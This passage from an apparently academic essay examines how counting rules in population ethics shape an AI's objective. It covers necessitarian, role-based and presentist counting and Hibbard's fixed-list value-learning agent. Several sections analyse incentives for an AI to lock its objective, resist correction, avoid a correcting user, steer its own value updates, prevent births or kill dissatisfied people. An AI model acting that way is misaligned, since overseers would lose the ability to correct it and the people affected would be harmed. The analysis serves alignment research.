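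But life extension does not make anybody else necessary. The counted group would still have at most about 8.3 billion living members, and a child born in 2030 would still be contingent, however long they lived. Shulman's argument thus refutes the claim that necessitarianism makes the far future unimportant, but it does not add people not yet born on Earth to the counted group.

Distant aliens, if they exist, would add to the counted group. Under standard physics, no influence travels faster than light, so for the next 10,000 years nothing an AI does today can affect who is born in a civilisation 10,000 light-years away. Everyone born there in that time is therefore necessary. After that, light from Earth affected by the AI's actions may begin to disturb the timing of conceptions there too, and births from then on would be contingent.

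The AI can help these aliens only if they are still alive when its help arrives. A radio message sent at once would arrive with the first disturbance. A spacecraft travelling at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about 100 years later, and one at 90% about 1,100 years later. Any delay in sending help adds to the wait. Most of the necessary aliens would therefore have to live for centuries, which Shulman thinks technology might allow in some civilisations. The reachable universe is so large that the expected number of such beings could be huge even if they are unlikely to exist near us.

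This argument is much more speculative than the one from life extension. Nobody knows whether there are any aliens within reach, how long they live or whether an AI could improve their lives. How much they would matter also depends on how the AI handles uncertainty. If it counts only people who exist in every possible result of every option, it ignores the aliens, because they may not exist. If it decides whom to count separately for each way the facts might turn out, it counts the aliens in every case where they exist, and they might be numerous enough to outweigh everyone on Earth.

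The result would be odd for a designer who wanted to protect people now alive. The AI might give no weight to the welfare of humanity's descendants and treat them as useful mainly for carrying help to strangers thousands of light-years away. A designer could avoid this by counting only humans, but then the argument would add nobody to the counted group.

### Counting only the effects of the next choice

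Considering only the AI's next choice would also keep more people in the counted group. Suppose Z would take a week to prepare, and today the AI can choose only between X and Y. Neither option prevents Cem's birth, so Cem counts and the AI chooses Y. Under this rule, a powerful AI could not exclude someone merely because some long and complicated plan would prevent that person's birth.

The rule's result depends on how the designer divides the AI's activity into choices. If the AI prepared Z for other reasons and reached the decision between X and Y a week later, all three options would be available and it would choose X, even though nothing about Ann's or Cem's welfare would have changed. If a single instruction could start the plan that prevents Cem's birth, Z is already an option today.

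The AI would also have to predict its own later choices. Suppose it is deciding whether to train nurses or repair roads this year. Next year it will decide whether to keep a fertility clinic open. If it predicts that it will keep the clinic open in either case, a child conceived with the clinic's help can count now. If it predicts that it will close the clinic after repairing the roads but not after training nurses, the child is contingent and does not count. So the AI's forecast of its own behaviour partly determines whom it counts, much as it did under actualism.

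Even if a designer could settle these points, considering only the AI's next choice would not stop that choice from affecting who will exist. Training nurses and repairing roads both affect when people travel, meet and have children. Sending a message a minute later could have the same effect.

### Counting people by role

A more promising repair is to identify people by description, even if a different individual would fit the description under each option. The AI could count "whoever is born next" in a town, or "the first child of this couple", just as a government can plan school places for next year's pupils without knowing who they will be.

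Philosophers call a choice better *de re* for a child if it is better for that particular individual, and better *de dicto* if whoever fits the description "the child" does better. In *Voices from another world*, Hare (2007) used *de dicto* betterness to develop a "role-affecting" approach to the non-identity problem.

Räsänen (2023), in *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem*, retells Hare's main example. Tess, a state safety officer, requires people to wear seat belts, which makes injuries in car accidents less severe. But accidents depend on split-second timing, and fastening a belt takes a few seconds. If Tess had banned seat belts instead, most of last year's victims would have set off earlier and had no accident, so the rule made things worse for most of them. Tess has still done a good job, because the victims, whoever they turned out to be, were hurt less badly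 than whoever the victims would have been without the rule.

The same approach settles the earlier choice between creating Healthy, with a welfare of 100, and Unhealthy, with a welfare of 1. An AI that counts the welfare of "the next child", whoever that is, creates Healthy, while a strict necessitarian AI counts neither child's welfare. Likewise, if the glass in the wood will wound somebody in a hundred years, the AI has a reason to bury it even if it doesn't know who would be hurt.

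Parfit had already considered and rejected this kind of answer when he discussed a 14-year-old girl who has a child now instead of waiting until she could give a child a better start. One can say that waiting would be better for "her child", but she would then have a different child, so her actual child is no worse off because she didn't wait. Parfit compared this to a general who always ends up on the winning side. The general might do so by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, and only winning battles shows military skill.

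Parfit's objection to Hare's moral theory is that it is unclear why a person should care about a role rather than the individuals who fill it. An AI's designer may not need that explanation if the rule leads to good decisions. But the rule also carries a practical danger, as the comparison with the general shows. An AI could raise the score of "whoever is born next" by improving that person's life, or by arranging for someone easier to satisfy to be born instead.

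David Boonin raises a similar objection, which Räsänen also discusses, with the case of a new doctor who has twice as many applicants as places. If the doctor's duty is to make "my patients" as healthy as possible, whoever they are, the doctor should accept the healthiest applicants and turn away the sick. Boonin argues that Tess's duty is to reduce the harm that accidents do, not to make sure that they happen to healthy people.

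Räsänen replies with a case in which a water inspector must send contaminated water to one of two districts. In the richer district, the health scores of those who fall ill would drop from 100 to 90. In the poorer one, they would drop from 80 to 75. Räsänen thinks the inspector should choose the richer district because the victims there would end up healthier, even though they would lose more. He says the doctor is giving people benefits while the inspector is protecting them from harm, and that choosing which child to have is more like the inspector's case.

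This distinction doesn't remove the danger when an AI is making the choice. A system that maximises the welfare of whoever fills a role will choose the highest-scoring candidate, whether its designer describes this as providing a benefit or avoiding a harm. Räsänen accepts a similar conclusion for parents, who on this view have a reason to choose the child who would be better off. An AI that influenced who was born across a whole population would apply that reason on a far larger scale. Counting by role would therefore restore the incentive to select who is born, which is one of the incentives that led designers to restrict the counted group, though only for as many people as there are roles.

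Counting by role also fails when the options lead to different numbers of people, as when one leads to two births and another to one.

| Option | First child | Second child | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two births | 90 | 20 | 110 | 55 |
| One birth | 60 | – | 60 | 60 |

Suppose the AI counts only roles that someone fills under both options. If it defines the role as "the first child born", it compares 90 with 60 and chooses two births. But "the last child born" is an equally correct description, and with that one the AI compares 20 with 60 and chooses one birth.

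Counting only roles filled under every option also brings back the problem of Ann and Cem. If the AI could prevent all births, nobody would fill any of the roles under that option, so no future child would count, even if the AI never considered taking it.

The designer could instead give an empty role a score of zero. The AI would then choose two births, because 110 is more than 60. This is total utilitarianism about future people, and it restores the incentive to keep creating people whose lives would be worth living. If the AI averaged over filled roles only, it would choose one birth and behave like an average utilitarian.

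Philosophers who favour comparing different possible people often avoid this difficulty by comparing only populations of equal size. Parfit's principle for such cases holds that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would otherwise have lived. He noted that several broader principles imply this one and conflict with each other when the numbers differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions later proposals that also apply only when one person can replace another one-to-one. With about 132 million births a year, two different plans for the world will almost never lead to exactly the same number of people.

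A fixed quota of roles would limit the AI's incentive to create people but not remove it. Suppose the AI counts the first 130 million children born each year and scores an empty place as zero. It would gain nothing from births beyond 130 million, but if only 120 million children were on the way, it would have a reason to bring about another 10 million. The designer would have to decide how many people should be born each year, because the AI would have an incentive to fill whatever quota was set.

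## Counting whoever is alive at each moment of decision

Before each decision, a presentist AI lists the people alive at that moment and ranks its options by those people's welfare alone. It does not need to work out which births depend on its choices. At the next decision it makes a new list, adding babies born since the last one and removing people who have died.

In symbols, let L(t) be the set of people alive at time t. The score of option o at that time is

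Vₜ(o) = Σ wᵢ(o), summed over every person i in L(t)

The sum includes people the option would kill, and their early deaths lower it. An AI that instead ranked outcomes by average welfare among the survivors could raise its score by letting the least satisfied people die. Hibbard's design in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) averages people's evaluations of possible futures. It avoids this problem by scoring a dead person as zero instead of removing them from the average.

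Presentism is easy to apply because the AI can tell who counts from a register of births and deaths, without forecasting who will exist. It also counts every living person. But a presentist AI ignores people until they are born. The forum post *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* gives the example of an improved kindergarten curriculum that takes six years to reach classrooms. A presentist AI would see no benefit to the future pupils, because they have not been born yet.

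The rule suits the many people who share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people, which Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls the "intuition of neutrality". For example, when economists value safer roads, they count the benefit to the people whose lives are saved, but almost never the welfare of descendants they later have. Broome shares the intuition but thinks it fails as a claim about which outcomes are better. Suppose a couple could have a child with a welfare of 1 or the same child with a welfare of 2. If each option is just as good as not having the child, then the two options must be equally good, but the second is plainly better.

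A presentist AI's ranking of these options depends on when it makes the comparison. Before the child is born, it is indifferent between no child, a child at 1 and a child at 2. After the birth, it prefers that the child have 2. This shift does little harm if nobody else is affected, but it creates a conflict when the child's gain makes someone already alive worse off.

### Ada and Ben

Suppose Ada is the only person alive today. Ben will be born tonight, and tomorrow the AI will have ten units of some resource to divide. Each person's welfare is the square root of the number of units they receive, so each extra unit helps less than the one before.

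Tomorrow, both people will count. If Ada receives x units, the AI's score will be √x + √(10 − x). This is highest when x is 5, because another unit would then help either person equally. An equal split scores 2√5, or about 4.47, while giving everything to Ada scores √10, or about 3.16.

Today, only Ada counts. Giving her all ten units scores 3.16, and the equal split scores √5, or about 2.24. The plan that scores higher under the AI's present objective will therefore score lower under its later one, which is called time inconsistency.

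If the AI foresees this, it has a reason to act before Ben is born. If preventing his birth uses up c units, Ada will receive 10 − c, which is better for her than an equal split whenever c is less than 5. The AI would give up just as many units to lock its objective so that it still counted only Ada after Ben's birth. The table shows what happens if either measure uses up four units, along with a compromise that uses up none.

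| What happens | Ada receives | Ben receives | Today's score | Tomorrow's score if everyone alive counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does not interfere | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| It prevents Ben's birth | 6 | – | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| It locks its objective | 6 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Compromise | 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |

The compromise is as good for Ada as either form of interference and much better for Ben. But if today's AI cannot rely on tomorrow's AI to keep the compromise, it will waste four units to secure Ada's six.

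The AI might also have gentler methods, such as delaying Ben's birth until after the division or putting the ten units in a trust for Ada today. The trust would leave Ben with nothing, just as a locked objective would, even though it looks like ordinary prudence.

The incentive grows the further ahead the AI plans. If the AI always divides resources equally among the living, and everyone benefits from them in the same way, today's AI would sacrifice up to the share of resources that would otherwise go to people not yet born. On the earlier population estimates, that share is less than 2% of the resources it will spend a year from now, but about 48% of those it will spend in 2066.

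Deaths can cause a similar conflict if the score measures how fully the world meets people's wishes. Ada might want the AI to look after her garden after she dies. A presentist AI gives that wish full weight while she is alive but stops counting it once she dies. To protect the garden, the AI would have to constrain its own later choices before her death.

### Why a maximiser keeps its objective

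Hibbard's Proposition 8.1 states conditions under which an AI will not choose to change its objective. In his model, every choice has two parts: an action to take now, and a policy for making all later choices. The agent scores each combination by the utility it expects to follow, and it uses its present utility function throughout. The proposition makes three assumptions:

- The environment affects the agent only through what the agent observes.
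- The agent has enough computing power to calculate every score exactly.
- It changes its policy only if the change is a strict improvement.

Under these assumptions, the agent never chooses to replace its policy, and so never chooses to replace its utility function. The proof is by contradiction. If switching to a new policy scored strictly higher than keeping the old one, the new policy would have to do strictly better in some later situation. This is impossible because the old policy, by definition, already picks the highest-scoring combination of action and policy in every situation.

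In the example, today's best policy gives Ada all ten units. A policy that also counts Ben would give her five, which is worse by today's utility function, so the AI would not choose it.

Hibbard had published an earlier version of the proposition in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which notes that it agrees with Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI agents will try to preserve their utility functions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues strengthened the result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). Hibbard's third assumption settles ties in favour of no change, so he shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily will make only changes that are harmless by its original utility function. The drawback for designers, they point out, is that such an agent will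 resist correction if its original utility function was wrong.

Hibbard wants an AI's objective to change as human values change. He argues that people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world according to outdated values, just as we would not want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore makes updates part of the agent's definition. Proposition 8.1 concerns changes that the agent chooses because they score well, so it does not rule out updates in which the program recomputes the utility function at set times, whatever the current function recommends. Hibbard suggests that the people already counted could decide by consensus, at each step, which new beings to add. A presentist AI would instead add everyone who had been born.

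### Motivated value selection

The AI can still act against the built-in updates. Between updates, it chooses whatever scores best by its current objective, and removing the next update may score very well. Hibbard acknowledges this and compares the AI to an agent that maximises utility under constraints, which will try to remove the constraints.

Armstrong (2015) named the problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. He imagines an agent that thinks baking cakes and causing deaths are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths. Under its current, evenly divided values, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths are worth 1.5, so asking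 has an expected score of only 1. The agent therefore prefers not to ask which is right.

Ben's birth will change a presentist AI's objective, just as the answer changes the objective of Armstrong's agent. The AI judges the results of that change by the objective it has now. Armstrong expects a capable agent to find subtle ways to steer such changes, for instance by asking leading questions or choosing whom to ask and when. A presentist AI could steer changes to its objective by influencing when people have children or how officials define a live birth.

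To solve this, Hibbard proposes a self-modelling agent, which learns from its own history how much value its actions have produced, as measured by a utility function that keeps changing. The agent thus learns to predict the updates to that function, so its definition no longer contains a step that conflicts with its choices. Hibbard adds a filter to stop the agent from making people easier to please, or creating new people who are. The filter compares how people would evaluate the same events before and after an action, and scores the action zero if the later evaluations are higher according to one of three tests, which differ in strictness.

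This filter would not protect Ben. Suppose the people alive just before each action evaluate its results. If the AI prevents Ben's birth, Ada has more and rates the outcome highly. She is still the only person alive afterwards, so the two evaluations agree and the action passes the filter. Hibbard also says that Proposition 8.1 does not cover the self-modelling agent, which must approximate its calculations, and he offers no proof that this agent would follow its designers' intentions.

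### Deciders who count only what they can affect

A similar conflict can arise even when successive deciders accept the same moral theory. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) discuss a causal domain restriction in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. Under this rule, an agent evaluates only the part of the world that its actions can still affect. An average utilitarian might adopt it to avoid counting the vast number of animals that have already lived. As time passes, people whose lives are over drop out of the calculation.

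In their example, two agents act in turn, each maximising average welfare among the people it can still affect. The first must create either an early person with welfare 0, whose life will be over before the second agent chooses, or a late person with welfare −1, whose life will not be over by then. The second agent then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

| First agent creates | Second agent creates | Average for the first agent | Average for the second agent |
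|---|---|---|---|
| Early person at 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Early person at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Late person at −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Late person at −1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the first agent creates the early person, the second ignores that person and creates one person at 6. If the first creates the late person, the second creates three people at 5, because a larger group dilutes the late person's bad life. The first agent foresees both responses and creates the late person, because it values that outcome at 3.5 and the other at 3. It chooses the worse life only to influence the second agent, and both agents would have preferred the early person followed by three people at 5 to the actual outcome.

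Adding up welfare instead of averaging it would solve this problem. The second agent would create three people at 5 in either case, so the first would have no reason to create the person at −1. But the conflict over Ada and Ben arises even with a sum, because the sum starts to include Ben once he is born.

### What the remedies cost

Tarsney and Thomas suggest that a single agent might avoid such conflicts through resolute choice, making a plan and sticking to it. If their two agents were one AI at different times, it could commit itself to the early person and three people at 5. But in Ada and Ben's case, an AI that could bind itself without using any resources would commit to giving Ada everything. It would accept a compromise only to save the resources that interfering would use up. If locking its objective used up four units, the AI would have to offer Ada at least six, leaving up to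 four for Ben. If it used up one unit, Ben could get at most one. Better commitment technology would therefore reduce waste but leave Ben worse off. Designers could require the AI to reserve an equal share for him, but they would then be counting Ben before he was born.

Another option is an AI that ignores how its objective will change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with a simulated agent that moves rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its initial objective wrongly rewards rocks, but a user will correct this if the agent passes by. An agent that plans for the change avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its current objective would govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

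A presentist AI of the second kind would expect to give Ada all ten units tomorrow whether or not Ben was born, so it would spend nothing to prevent his birth. The next day it would divide the units equally between them. But its plans would sometimes fail because it had misjudged what it would do later. Suppose it could spend four units today and six tomorrow to build Ada a house worth eleven units to her. Today the AI would begin building, since √11 is more than √10. Tomorrow, finishing the house would score √11, or about 3.32, while dividing the remaining six units would score 2√3, or about 3.46. The AI would abandon the house, leaving Ada and Ben with three units each instead of the five they would have had if it had never started building.

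Armstrong's value-change indifference produces similar behaviour by adjusting the score. When the objective changes, the AI subtracts the score it expects under the new objective and adds the score it would have expected under the old one. Here it subtracts 4.47 and adds 3.16, so the total it expects doesn't change when Ben joins the counted group. Armstrong accepts that such an agent has no motive to preserve the machinery that updates its values and might build other agents without it. It would also sacrifice anything it was going to value later for a tiny gain now, so before Ben is counted, the AI might ruin his prospects to give Ada a trivial benefit.

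Neither design removes every reason to prevent Ben's birth. The formal results assume that changing the objective has no other effect on the world, but Ben's birth would have other effects. If he would use up one unit that would otherwise go to Ada, an AI that counts only Ada would spend up to one unit to prevent his birth, even if it ignored how his birth would change its objective.

A designer could instead have the AI judge tomorrow's results by tomorrow's objective. This removes the conflict but brings back the incentive to create people. If n people share the ten units equally, their total score is √(10n), which rises with n. Armstrong proposes a further condition, "conservation of expected ethics", under which an agent cannot expect its own actions to shift its values in a particular direction. Presentism breaks this condition whenever the AI can influence a birth. If Ben is certain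 to count tomorrow, the AI must already count him today to satisfy the condition.

Giving future people partial weight is a compromise between these positions. In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) describes a theory of Partha Dasgupta's in which each population judges outcomes by giving its own members full weight and everyone else a weight between zero and one. Suppose today's AI gives Ben half weight. Its ideal division is then eight units for Ada and two for Ben, and it would give up as much as one unit to lock that in. It would no longer want to prevent Ben's birth, because an equal split scores 1.5 × √5, or 3.35, while Ada alone with ten units scores 3.16. But for the same reason, it would now want to create Ben if he were not already on the way. So as Ben's weight rises from zero, the incentive to create people returns before the incentive to lock the objective disappears.

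Dasgupta's two-stage procedure, which came up in the benign addition case, would protect Ben only if he was born. In that case, its first stage would select the equal split, which rules out locking the objective to favour Ada. But at the second stage, an AI that gives outsiders no weight compares that split with Ada living alone, and it would still give up as many as five units to prevent Ben's birth.

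The AI could also count the people who would have existed if it had followed some harmless default plan. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes this approach for reward functions in general. If Ben would have been born under the default, he would count from the start, and preventing his birth would not remove him from the group. But because small changes in timing change who is conceived, after a few generations the group would consist almost entirely of people who were never born and would exclude most of the actual population.

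The simplest way to end the conflict is to keep the list of people who count fixed. If the AI counts only Ada both today and tomorrow, it gives her all ten units under either day's objective and gains nothing by locking either one. Ben and everyone born after him receive nothing unless helping them also helps Ada.

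## Fixing the list of people when the system starts

Hibbard's value-learning agent is a detailed design built around such a list. He published its two-stage structure in 2012 and described it at length in his book. The design was meant for an AI that could model the whole of human society, far more powerful than the leading systems of the time, which played Atari games and won television quizzes. Hibbard conceded that no computer in this universe could calculate the design's equations exactly, so any real version would have to approximate them.

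### A system that watches before it acts

Hibbard began with a circular problem. People cannot write down their own values accurately, so an AI would have to learn them by observing people, much as translation software works better when it learns from examples than when it follows linguists' rules. But only a powerful AI could learn these values well, and a powerful AI is dangerous until it has learned them. He therefore divided the work between two agents.

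The first agent only observes the world and reports the model that best explains everything it has observed. To learn how the world responds to an AI's actions, it needs examples of such actions. Hibbard supplies these through many separate assistants. Each talks to one person and never to another assistant, so that none learns enough about society to manipulate it. He argues that the first agent has nothing to gain from a false report, because it judges models by past observations, which the report cannot change.

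The second agent acts. When its designers create it, they list the humans then alive, and Hibbard calls this list D. The agent uses the model to simulate each person on the list. It lets the simulated person explore a possible future, and then asks for a rating between 0 and 1. Simulated parents or guardians answer for young children. The agent's objective is the average rating:

U(F) = [r₁(F) + r₂(F) + … + rₙ(F)] / n

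Here n is the number of people on D, and rᵢ(F) is the rating that person i, as they were when the agent started, gives to future F.

The limits of 0 and 1 stop anyone from dominating the average by giving enormous ratings, and Hibbard compares them to the principle of one person, one vote. The comparison is loose, because only differences between a person's ratings affect the agent's choice. Someone who uses the whole scale has a great deal of influence, and someone who gives every future the same rating has none. If one person rates future X at 1 and future Y at 0, and two others rate X at 0.3 and Y at 0.6, the agent chooses X, because its ratings total 1.6 and Y's total 1.2, although two of the three people prefer Y.

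### Two protections against easy ratings

The closed list is the first protection against an agent creating people who are easy to please. In the ten-person example, the 90 newcomers would not be on D, so their perfect satisfaction would not raise the average, and the agent would gain nothing by creating them.

Fixing the list keeps newcomers' own ratings out of the calculation, but the agent could still have reasons to influence births, because the people on the list have opinions about them. If they want grandchildren, the agent should help them have some. If they would rather keep the land and energy that newcomers would use, it should discourage births.

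The second protection is that the agent judges futures by the standards people had when the system started. In 2001, Hibbard proposed that an AI learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later saw that such an AI might alter people so that they looked happy whatever happened to them. Ratings from people's future selves have the same weakness. Suppose a woman would rate an uneventful future at 0.4, but the agent could drug her so that she rated it at 1. To prevent this, Hibbard has the agent show the drugged future to a simulation of the woman as she was at the start, who might rate it at 0.1.

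Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analysed this kind of objective mathematically for an AI that serves one person. In one of their examples, an AI can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist by exposing him to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores minus 100 by his original standards, but each later one scores plus 100 by the standards he has acquired. An AI that judges each step by the user's standards at the time will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. An AI that always uses his original standards will never convert him.

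But if the user already believes in conspiracies when the AI starts, the second AI will keep him that way and draw him back if he begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

Initial standards can also give an AI a reason to change people. Suppose a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even when he is miserable and wants to stop. The second protection therefore removes the reward for lowering people's standards, but not the reward for changing people to reach a future they once rated highly.

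Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI serving people whose preferences change. They found that each one either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing.

### Counting the dead

A fixed list also needs a rule for people who die. Suppose D has five members, who rate the future they expect at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. The agent can leave things as they are, raise the fifth person's rating to 0.3, or kill that person.

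| Action | Average if the dead leave the list | Average if the dead score zero |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Help the fifth person | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Kill the fifth person | 0.75 | 0.60 |

If the dead leave the list, killing the fifth person gets the highest score. The agent would then have the same reason to kill the fourth person, and would stop only when the person at 0.9 was the only one left. If the dead stay on the list and score zero, the agent should help the fifth person instead. Hibbard considered removing people only after they had died, which would not reward killing them. But the objective would then change in a way the agent's plans did not allow for, so he preferred to score the dead as zero.

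Counting a dead person as zero does not rule out killing, and it protects dissatisfied people least. The fifth person contributes only 0.1 to the total. If that person's death would raise the other four people's contributions by 0.03 each, the gain of 0.12 would exceed the loss of 0.1, so an agent maximizing the total should kill that person.

Hibbard's final formula reduces this problem by passing each rating through a curve that is steeper at the bottom than at the top, so that helping the dissatisfied raises the average more. He compares it to progressive taxation. One suitable curve is f(x) = (3x − x²)/2. With this curve, the fifth person's death lowers the sum of the adjusted ratings by 0.145 and the others' gains add only about 0.088, so the agent does not kill that person. It still would if each of the others' original ratings rose by more than 0.05. How well the curve protects the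 least satisfied depends on how steep the designer makes it.

Hibbard also considered having the agent maximise the lowest rating, an idea he took from the philosopher John Rawls. This rule fails if somebody on the list would rate every possible future at zero, because nothing the agent does can then raise the minimum, so it has no reason to help anyone. If the dead score zero, the first death has the same effect, and on a list of eight billion people someone would die almost at once. Giving the dead their last rating would not help if the person who died had been the least satisfied. Removing the dead from the list, or giving them a higher score, would reward the agent for killing the least satisfied person.

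A more recent proposal shows that the treatment of death can matter just as much when the AI measures something other than satisfaction. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive an objective from each person's power, meaning roughly how many different goals that person could achieve. Someone who can choose freely among eight goals has 3 bits of power, because 2³ = 8. In its simplest form, the objective combines people's power as follows:

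P = −log₂(2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + … + 2^(−Iₙ))

Here Iᵢ is person i's power in bits. Two people with 3 bits each give P = 2. If one dies and is dropped from the sum, P rises to 3, so the AI would be rewarded for the death. If the dead person stays in the sum with zero bits, P falls to about −0.17. Adding a third person with 3 bits lowers P from 2 to about 1.42, so an AI that counted whoever was alive would also have a reason to prevent births. Fixing the set of people, and keeping those who die in it, removes both incentives. Heitzig and Potham take the set of humans as given, and say that questions about population ethics and who counts as human are likely to arise in very large settings.

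### When the ratings go out of date

Hibbard's equation gives a zero to people who are dead at the time the ratings come from. If that time is always when the system starts, everyone on the list is alive then, so the zero never applies. Each simulated person instead rates all futures, including those in which they have died. Most people would give their own early death a low rating, so they would still have some protection. But a mother might give a high rating to a future in which she had died and her children were flourishing.

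The two treatments of death differ most once everyone on the list has died. If a person scores zero in any future where they are dead, every future scores zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. If the agent instead keeps consulting simulations of people as they were at the start, it will follow their opinions for as long as it runs, so a system started in 2026 would still follow the judgements of 2026 in the year 3000.

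Children on the list would have an even stronger complaint. Simulated parents answer for anyone too young to rate a future, so someone who was two when the system started would have a parent's judgement in place of their own for the rest of their life.

Hibbard thought serving outdated values was more dangerous than letting the agent's objective change. Two recent papers give this worry some support. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that current alignment methods still treat values as fixed, even though values shift through cultural drift, between generations and when circumstances change abruptly. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that people's moral preferences can be unstable over time, and separates changes an AI should follow, such as those that reflect a better-considered view, from changes it should ignore. A simulation of someone's past self can't make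 that distinction because it ignores every later change.

Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic updates may not undo lock-in. If an AI has kept a user believing in conspiracy theories, the user will probably ask for more of them at the next update.

### Letting the list choose its successors

At each of Hibbard's updates, the list's current members would decide by consensus who counts as human, so beings "created by novel means" could join if they deserved it. The suggestion covers existing members as well as newcomers, so the group could presumably also remove people.

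If consensus means unanimity, one objector among eight billion people could keep a newborn child off the list. If it means a majority, a small majority could entrench itself. Suppose 51 members favour one policy and 49 favour another, and 30 young people are waiting to join, 15 on each side. If the 51 admit only the 15 who agree with them, their lead grows from 2 to 17.

Updating the list also brings back the incentive that the closed list removed. Suppose the agent judges each future by the people who will be on the list by then. In the ten-person example, it could create the 90 fully satisfied newcomers, get the ten to admit them, and raise the average from 0.5 to 0.95. It would do best to create people who are easy to please and likely to be voted in. If it instead judges every future by the present list, it gains nothing from the newcomers' ratings, but it has the same reason as a presentist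 AI to control who joins.

Hibbard's filter, which compares ratings of the same events from before and after an action, would stop the agent from creating the 90 newcomers. The original ten rate the outcome at 0.5 and the enlarged group rates it at 0.95. The difference is +0.45, so the action fails the filter and scores zero.

The three versions of the filter can give different results when the difference changes over time. Suppose it is −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2 at four successive times. The strictest version rejects the action because some of the differences are positive. The second allows it because they average slightly below zero. The third gives more weight to later times, and rejects it because the weighted sum, 1 × (−0.3) + 2 × (−0.1) + 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 = 0.6, is positive.

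The filter can also reject good actions. Suppose a new maternity hospital would improve ten people's lives, raising their average rating of the world from 0.5 to 0.6. It would also save two babies, who would grow up, join the list and rate the same world at 0.9. The enlarged group's average would be 0.65, which is 0.05 higher than the original ten's new average of 0.6. If that gap persists, the hospital fails all three versions of the test and scores zero, so the agent does not build it. If the two children would instead grow up to rate the world at 0.5, the enlarged group's average would be about 0.58, and the hospital would pass. An agent with this filter still has a reason to influence who is born, but now it avoids adding people who would be more satisfied than those already on the list.

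### Copies of people on the list

Computers might one day run detailed copies of human minds, known as uploads. Hibbard's formula is fairly robust to copying as long as the list stays closed and the ratings come from the start. Each listed person has one entry, so they give each future one rating, however many copies of them that future contains. The simulated person can decide how good it would be to have eight copies, and whether the copies would really be them. Listed people might give different answers, and the agent could use those answers without a theory of personal identity.

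At the first update, however, the agent must decide whom to ask. Suppose the list contains Olga, who rates her life at 0.9, and Pavel, who rates his at 0.3. The agent can help Pavel, or it can make eight copies of either person, and each copy would rate its life at 0.9. The table compares a rule that gives every copy its own place on the list with a rule that gives all versions of a person one shared place, whose rating is the average of theirs.

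| Action | Every copy has its own place | Copies share one place |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Raise Pavel to 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Make eight copies of Olga | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Make eight contented copies of Pavel | 0.84 | 0.87 |

If every copy gets its own place on the list, the agent should make copies instead of helping Pavel. This restores the incentive to create people who are easy to please, except that the new people are copies of someone on the list.

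Making copies share one place on the list removes the reward for copying Olga but increases the reward for copying Pavel. His eight contented copies hold eight-ninths of his place, so the original Pavel's dissatisfaction has little effect on the objective, although his life has not improved. A designer could use the lowest rating among the copies instead, but that would bring back the problems of maximising the minimum. Counting only the original body would treat a person who had moved permanently to a computer as dead.

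The same problem arises with voting. *Ideas wanted*, a forum post about a society of uploads, asks what would happen to "one person, one vote" if people could copy themselves repeatedly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that mass-produced digital minds could have much stronger claims to resources and influence than any human. Beings that can also merge would make counting even harder. *New in Draft*, a post introducing an article about unfamiliar kinds of AI, describes "fission-fusion monsters" that can divide and merge at will. Such a being could split into a thousand members just before each update and merge back into one afterwards.

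### Fission and the size of the list

Fission, in which one person divides into two or more, raises the question of how many people were on the list to begin with. In Thornley's example, surgeons divide Anna's brain, and two people result. They cannot both be Anna in the ordinary sense, because they are not the same person as each other. Philosophers have offered two main solutions.

On one view, Anna ceases to exist and two new people replace her. An AI with a fixed list should then treat the operation as her death, however well the two new people live.

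The other solution, the multiple-occupancy view, is that two people shared one body until the operation. An accurate list should then have had two entries for Anna from the start. If the agent is going to divide Olga into a thousand people next year, a thousand people already occupy her body today. The number of people on the list therefore depends on what the agent does later, even though its designers tried to settle it in advance.

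This would also give enormous weight to people who will later divide, even before they do. If Olga has a headache today, a thousand people have it, so the agent should relieve it before helping 999 people with equally bad headaches who will never divide. Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, point out that combining the multiple-occupancy view with the aim of maximising total good produces a new kind of utility monster. A utility monster is a being that gains so much from resources that a maximiser should give it everything. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, defends the multiple-occupancy view against the charge that it conflicts with everyday ethical thinking. Even if that defence succeeds, an agent that adds up welfare or ratings would still count Olga a thousand times.

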